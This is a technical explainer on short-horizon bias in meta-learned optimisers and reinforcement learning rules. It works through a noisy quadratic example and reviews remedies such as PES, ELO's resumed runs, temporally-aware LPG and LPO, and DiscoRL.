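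The outer loop scores the optimiser by the loss of the network it trains, summed over a run of $N$ steps and averaged over tasks $\tau$:

$$\min_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N} L(\theta_n;\, \phi, \tau)\right]$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the trained network's weights after $n$ steps, and $N$ is the lifetime. The weights a learned optimiser produces depend on the data in every run, so it always adapts, unlike a bandit agent that takes the safe arm every time. But its rule may work in general, or it may work only because the training runs are short. Developers have a strong reason to keep those runs short, since meta-training can take thousands of outer-loop updates and each needs a new run or part of one.

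### Why a short run favours small steps

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, analysed the effect of short runs on a noisy quadratic loss, a bowl-shaped function that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Direction $i$ has curvature $h_i$, and the gradient is noisy because each step uses only a small sample of the data. Let $A_i$ be the expected squared distance from the best weight in that direction. One step of SGD with step size $\alpha$ changes it to

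$$A_i' = (1-\alpha h_i)^2 A_i + \alpha^2 h_i^2 \sigma_i^2$$

The first term is what remains of the old distance, and the second is new error from the noise, whose variance is $\sigma_i^2$. The loss is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i A_i$, plus a constant that no optimiser can remove.

In an invented example with two directions, the steep one has $h=1$ and the flat one has $h=0.01$, with a noise variance of 1 in both. The steep direction starts at its best weight and the flat one starts 10 away, so the initial loss is 0.5 (leaving out the constant). The table shows the expected loss for several step sizes.

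| Step size | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.499 | 0.491 | 0.396 |
| 0.175 | 0.530 | 0.400 | 0.063 |
| 0.44 | 0.599 | 0.348 | 0.141 |
| 0.44 for 900 steps, then 0.03 | 0.599 | 0.348 | 0.008 |

The best constant step sizes for runs of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps are about 0.012, 0.44 and 0.175. In ten steps, even a step size of 0.44 removes less than a tenth of the loss in the flat direction, while noise pushes the weight in the steep direction away from its best value. An outer loop that scored only ten steps would therefore select 0.012. With that step size, training has made hardly any progress after 100 steps, and after 1,000 steps the loss is about six times that of the best constant step size.

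Like trial pulls in the bandit, the large step size increases the loss at first and needs time to make up for it. It overtakes a step size of 0.012 at step 39. Its benefit is progress in the flat direction, whereas the trial pulls provided information.

The schedule in the last row does much better than any constant step size. Large steps first bring the weight in the flat direction close to its best value, and small steps then remove the noise that has built up in the steep direction. This second stage is quick, so an optimiser can leave it until near the end. A rule trained on short runs learns to take small steps straight away, because removing the noise is the only improvement it has time to make.

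Short-horizon bias arises only when there is both noise and unequal curvature. Suppose every direction has $h=1$ and starts with $A=1$, and the noise variance is again 1. The best step sizes are then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on for a run of any length, so looking one step ahead is enough to find them. Wu and colleagues found that choosing the step size and momentum (the share of the last update carried into the next) by looking one step ahead is also optimal when there is no noise.

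### How large the bias is in practice

Wu and colleagues tested the theory on a noisy quadratic with 1,000 directions, comparing three ways to choose the step size and momentum for a run of 250 steps. A schedule optimised for the loss at the end of the run reached a loss of 4.25, and the best constant values reached 42.19. Choosing the values at each step to minimise the loss after that step reached 63.86, which was worse than keeping the best constant values. The optimised schedule hardly reduced the loss in the steepest directions at first and began to lower the step size only after about 50 steps.

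Real networks showed the same pattern. Wu and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST with the step size

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha_0}{(1+t/5000)^\beta}$$

and let an outer loop choose $\alpha_0$ and $\beta$ for runs of 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. The chosen $\beta$ differed by more than two orders of magnitude between the shortest and longest runs. When they used each schedule for 20,000 steps, the one chosen for 100 steps ended with a training loss over a thousand times higher than the one chosen for 20,000. The differences in classification error were smaller, but the network trained with the 100-step schedule was still severely undertrained.

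The form of the schedule probably exaggerates this result. Halving the step size within 100 steps requires a $\beta$ of about 35, which reduces the step size by a factor of about $3\times10^{24}$ by step 20,000. A schedule that is sensible for 100 steps can therefore stop training later.

A second experiment found the bias without such a formula. The outer loop readjusted the step size and momentum throughout training on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 photographs, using a five-step lookahead each time. The step size quickly fell to a very small value from every starting point, and training was much slower than with a constant step size tuned by hand. When Wu and colleagues removed the noise by using the same batch of data for all five steps, the step sizes instead became so large that training was unstable. The two-direction example shows why. Without noise, the steep direction would stay at its best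 weight whatever the step size, so the best choice for a single step would be 100, which solves the flat direction at once.

A biased method can still be useful if the alternative is worse. Clarke, Oldewage and Hernández-Lobato (2021), in *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, adjusted step sizes, momentum and weight decay during a single training run, looking back over only five steps. They acknowledge the risk of short-horizon bias but report practical improvements. They started from random settings, many of them poor, whereas Wu and colleagues used a carefully tuned step size as their comparison. Short-horizon adjustment can therefore improve on a poor setting even if it does much worse than a well-tuned one.

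The bias also doesn't matter if the real runs are as short as the training runs, because the rule that suits a short run is then the right one. Wu and colleagues give few-shot learning as an example. MAML, for instance, takes only a few gradient steps on each task.

### Longer runs and what they cost

Longer training runs are the most direct remedy, but computation grows with their length, and gradients passed back through a long run tend to explode or vanish. The optimiser also makes poor updates early in meta-training, and over a long run these can accumulate and push the trained network into regions where its loss diverges. Researchers therefore use several methods to include some long runs while keeping others short.

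One way to train a learned optimiser is to choose the length of each training run at random. Huang and colleagues describe the usual method, in which the probability of a length of $N$ steps is proportional to $1/N$. With lengths between 100 and 2,000, half the runs are shorter than about 450 steps, and only 23% last beyond step 1,000. This takes little compute, but every run includes the early steps, so the optimiser is trained far more on those than on the later ones.

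Another approach is to lengthen the runs gradually during meta-training, so that the optimiser is trained on long runs only once its updates have become reliable. If the runs lengthen too quickly, training becomes unstable. Huang and colleagues tried this approach with maximum lengths of 10,000 and 30,000 steps, and training with the shorter maximum was more stable and gave better results.

A third approach updates the optimiser after each part of a run, for example every 50 steps, without waiting for the end. If each part counts only its own loss, the bias returns, because an update that does harm 200 steps later gets no blame for it. Persistent evolution strategies (PES) is a method that corrects for this. It makes small random changes to the optimiser's weights, called perturbations, and estimates from the resulting losses which changes help. It draws a new perturbation for each part but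 lets the run continue. If the third part goes badly, the cause may lie in any of the first three perturbations, so PES relates the loss to their sum:

$$\hat g_k = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,(\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 + \dots + \epsilon_k)\,L_k$$

Here $\epsilon_k$ is the perturbation for part $k$, $L_k$ is the loss in that part and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the perturbations. Averaged over many runs, the sum of these estimates gives the correct gradient for a slightly smoothed version of the whole-run objective. The disadvantage is noise, because the variance of the summed perturbations grows in proportion to $k$. In a run of 2,000 steps divided into parts of 50, this variance is 40 times as large for the last part as for the first.

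Wu and colleagues suggested addressing the causes of the bias instead, by reducing the noise with larger batches or by rescaling the directions to make their curvatures more alike. Short runs might then be good enough.

### Resuming from the difficult part of a run

ELO, a July 2026 method from Huang and colleagues, keeps most runs short but lets them start where earlier ones left off. Each run lasts between 100 and 2,000 steps. When it ends, ELO saves the state of the network being trained from the step where its loss was lowest. The next run continues from a saved state with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise starts afresh, so a chain of short runs can reach very late steps. In a test of different probabilities, the latest step reached was 5,153 with a probability of 0.1 and 91,221 with 0.9.

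Late states are difficult for an untrained optimiser, so ELO first trains it to imitate a standard hand-designed optimiser. The training signal then shifts gradually from imitation to the trained network's loss, so the learned optimiser can outperform the one it imitated.

Meta-training used four datasets of 8×8-pixel images and a network with one hidden layer of 32 units. It took less than seven hours on one GPU. Huang and colleagues then used the optimisers to train much larger image classifiers on ImageNet for 50,000 steps, 25 times the longest run in meta-training. The table gives the accuracy for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. The hand-designed baseline is AdamW, a standard version of Adam.

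| Optimiser | Meta-training | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | None | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Simple learned optimiser | Random lengths up to 2,000 steps | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Simple learned optimiser | Gradual lengthening, with imitation | 71.9% | 67.7% |
| Simple learned optimiser | ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | Random lengths up to 2,000 steps | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 | ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

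ELO helped the simple optimiser, the one with 39 inputs described above, far more than it helped Celo2, which was already about as good as AdamW. Celo2 adds a step that equalises the size of its updates across the different directions of each weight matrix. It also normalises the overall size of these updates, so it has little opportunity to learn to shrink its steps too early. Its smaller gain from ELO fits Wu and colleagues' suggestion that better scaling reduces the bias.

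Longer runs account for only part of ELO's improvement. In tests with a small language model, imitation alone improved the simple optimiser substantially, while resuming runs without imitation made meta-training unstable and gave poor results. Combining the two worked best, and the advantage over imitation alone grew later in training, as expected if the optimiser learns something about late steps from the long runs.

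A separate comparison varied only the probability of resuming. In a 10,000-step test on small images, a low probability worked best. On a language model with 124 million parameters, trained for about 19,000 steps, higher probabilities worked better. This suggests that training the optimiser on late steps matters more for longer runs, but the two tests also differed in network size and kind of data.

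With ELO, Celo2 reached a lower loss than AdamW or Muon, a strong recent optimiser designed for weight matrices, on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. Huang and colleagues had used the larger model to choose the resume probability, so that result slightly favours ELO. Muon did best on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. All three runs lasted between 18,000 and 20,000 steps, so run length can't explain why Celo2 lost its advantage. More likely, four tiny image tasks are too little preparation for a model of that size. Huang and colleagues say their optimisers generalise less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. ELO also made meta-training 24% slower for Celo2 and 36% slower for the simple optimiser.

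### Reinforcement learning rules that know how much time is left

An outer loop can also learn the rule a reinforcement learning agent uses to improve from its rewards. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) trained such a rule, called LPG, only on toy environments, and it still achieved non-trivial performance on Atari games. LPG's inputs do not include how long the agent will train, so the same rule has to serve both the start of a long run, when there is plenty of time to explore, and the end of a short one.

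*Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jackson, Lu and colleagues, 2024) adds two inputs to LPG: the fraction of training completed, $n/N$, and the logarithm of the total length, $\log N$. It trains this version on small grid worlds with runs of various lengths, then tests it on new grid worlds, again with a range of run lengths. The version with time inputs ended with a higher return than LPG at every length. On one task with sparse rewards, it reached the maximum in an eighth of the steps LPG needed. On another task with frequent rewards, it kept improving after LPG had stopped.

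The new rule changed its strategy to suit the length of the run. In longer runs, it kept the agent's choices unpredictable for longer. At any given step, an agent on a long run usually performed worse than one on a short run, but it finished with a higher return. Short-horizon training discourages this trade-off. Giving LPG a hand-designed step-size schedule made no significant difference, so the benefit came from changing the rule itself over time.

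Jackson and colleagues also modified LPO, a learned rule that controls how far each update may change an agent's behaviour. Early in training, the modified LPO did not limit how far the probability of an action could rise if it had done better than expected, but it did limit how far the probability could fall if the action had done worse. By the end of training, it limited increases but not decreases. Jackson and colleagues describe this as a shift from optimism to pessimism. It encourages the agent to try many actions at first and then settle on the reliable ones.

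The modified LPO was trained on only one game, a simplified Space Invaders, in runs of ten million steps. It did better than the original LPO and PPO, a standard hand-designed algorithm, on a wide range of other games and simulated bodies, though the comparison used only three random seeds. The runs with simulated bodies lasted 50 million steps. The rule's only time input was $n/N$, so it spread the same change in strategy over five times as many steps.

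Stretching a schedule this way is less risky for a learning rule than for the agents in Lange and Sprekeler's grid world, because exploring first and settling later makes sense in a training run of almost any length. But the user still has to know in advance how long the run will be.

Time inputs did not help when the outer loop optimised over a short horizon. The original LPG learned from truncated gradients, which pass back through only part of an agent's training. Jackson and colleagues trained the version with time inputs the same way and compared it with one trained by evolution strategies, which score each perturbed rule by the agent's return at the end of the whole run. The version trained with truncated gradients had a lower return at every run length. It responded to the fraction of training that had passed, but it followed nearly the same schedule in long and short runs. The two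 training methods differ in both how they estimate gradients and which part of the run counts, so the comparison does not prove that the short horizon alone caused the failure.

### More varied environments for discovering rules

A rule trained on long enough runs may still work well only in the environments in which it was trained. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) gave an early sign of this. It searched for new algorithms by testing thousands of candidates, and searching with two simple control tasks produced better algorithms than searching with one.

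DeepMind's DiscoRL applies the idea on a much larger scale. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for their *Nature* paper, describes how a neural network replaces the usual hand-written loss function. Many agents learn with this network at the same time, each in its own environment, and the outer loop adjusts the network to improve their performance. The agents also make predictions whose meaning nobody specifies in advance. In the finished rule, these predictions carried information about events some way in the future, such as large rewards.

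The first version, Disco57, trained on 57 Atari games. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues tested it on two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30, and then added these to the training set to produce Disco103. They tested both versions on three games that neither had trained on: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that the rule improved as they increased the total amount of experience and the number, diversity and complexity of the training environments.

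This is encouraging evidence that varied environments lead to more general rules, but the step from Disco57 to Disco103 does not show which kind of variety matters, because it added more environments, new types of environment and harder ones at the same time. DiscoRL also learns from gradients passed back through the agents' training, the approach that failed to adapt to run length in Jackson and colleagues' experiment. Its success on new games shows that such gradients can produce a widely useful rule, but it does not show that the rule adjusts to run length.

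Designing more environments by hand is slow, so *GREMLIN* (2026) investigates whether random neural networks can serve as environments. It uses DiscoRL's framework to train one rule on 16 of these networks, then tests the rule on six games designed by people. It is still unclear whether longer meta-training on such environments could produce a competitive rule.
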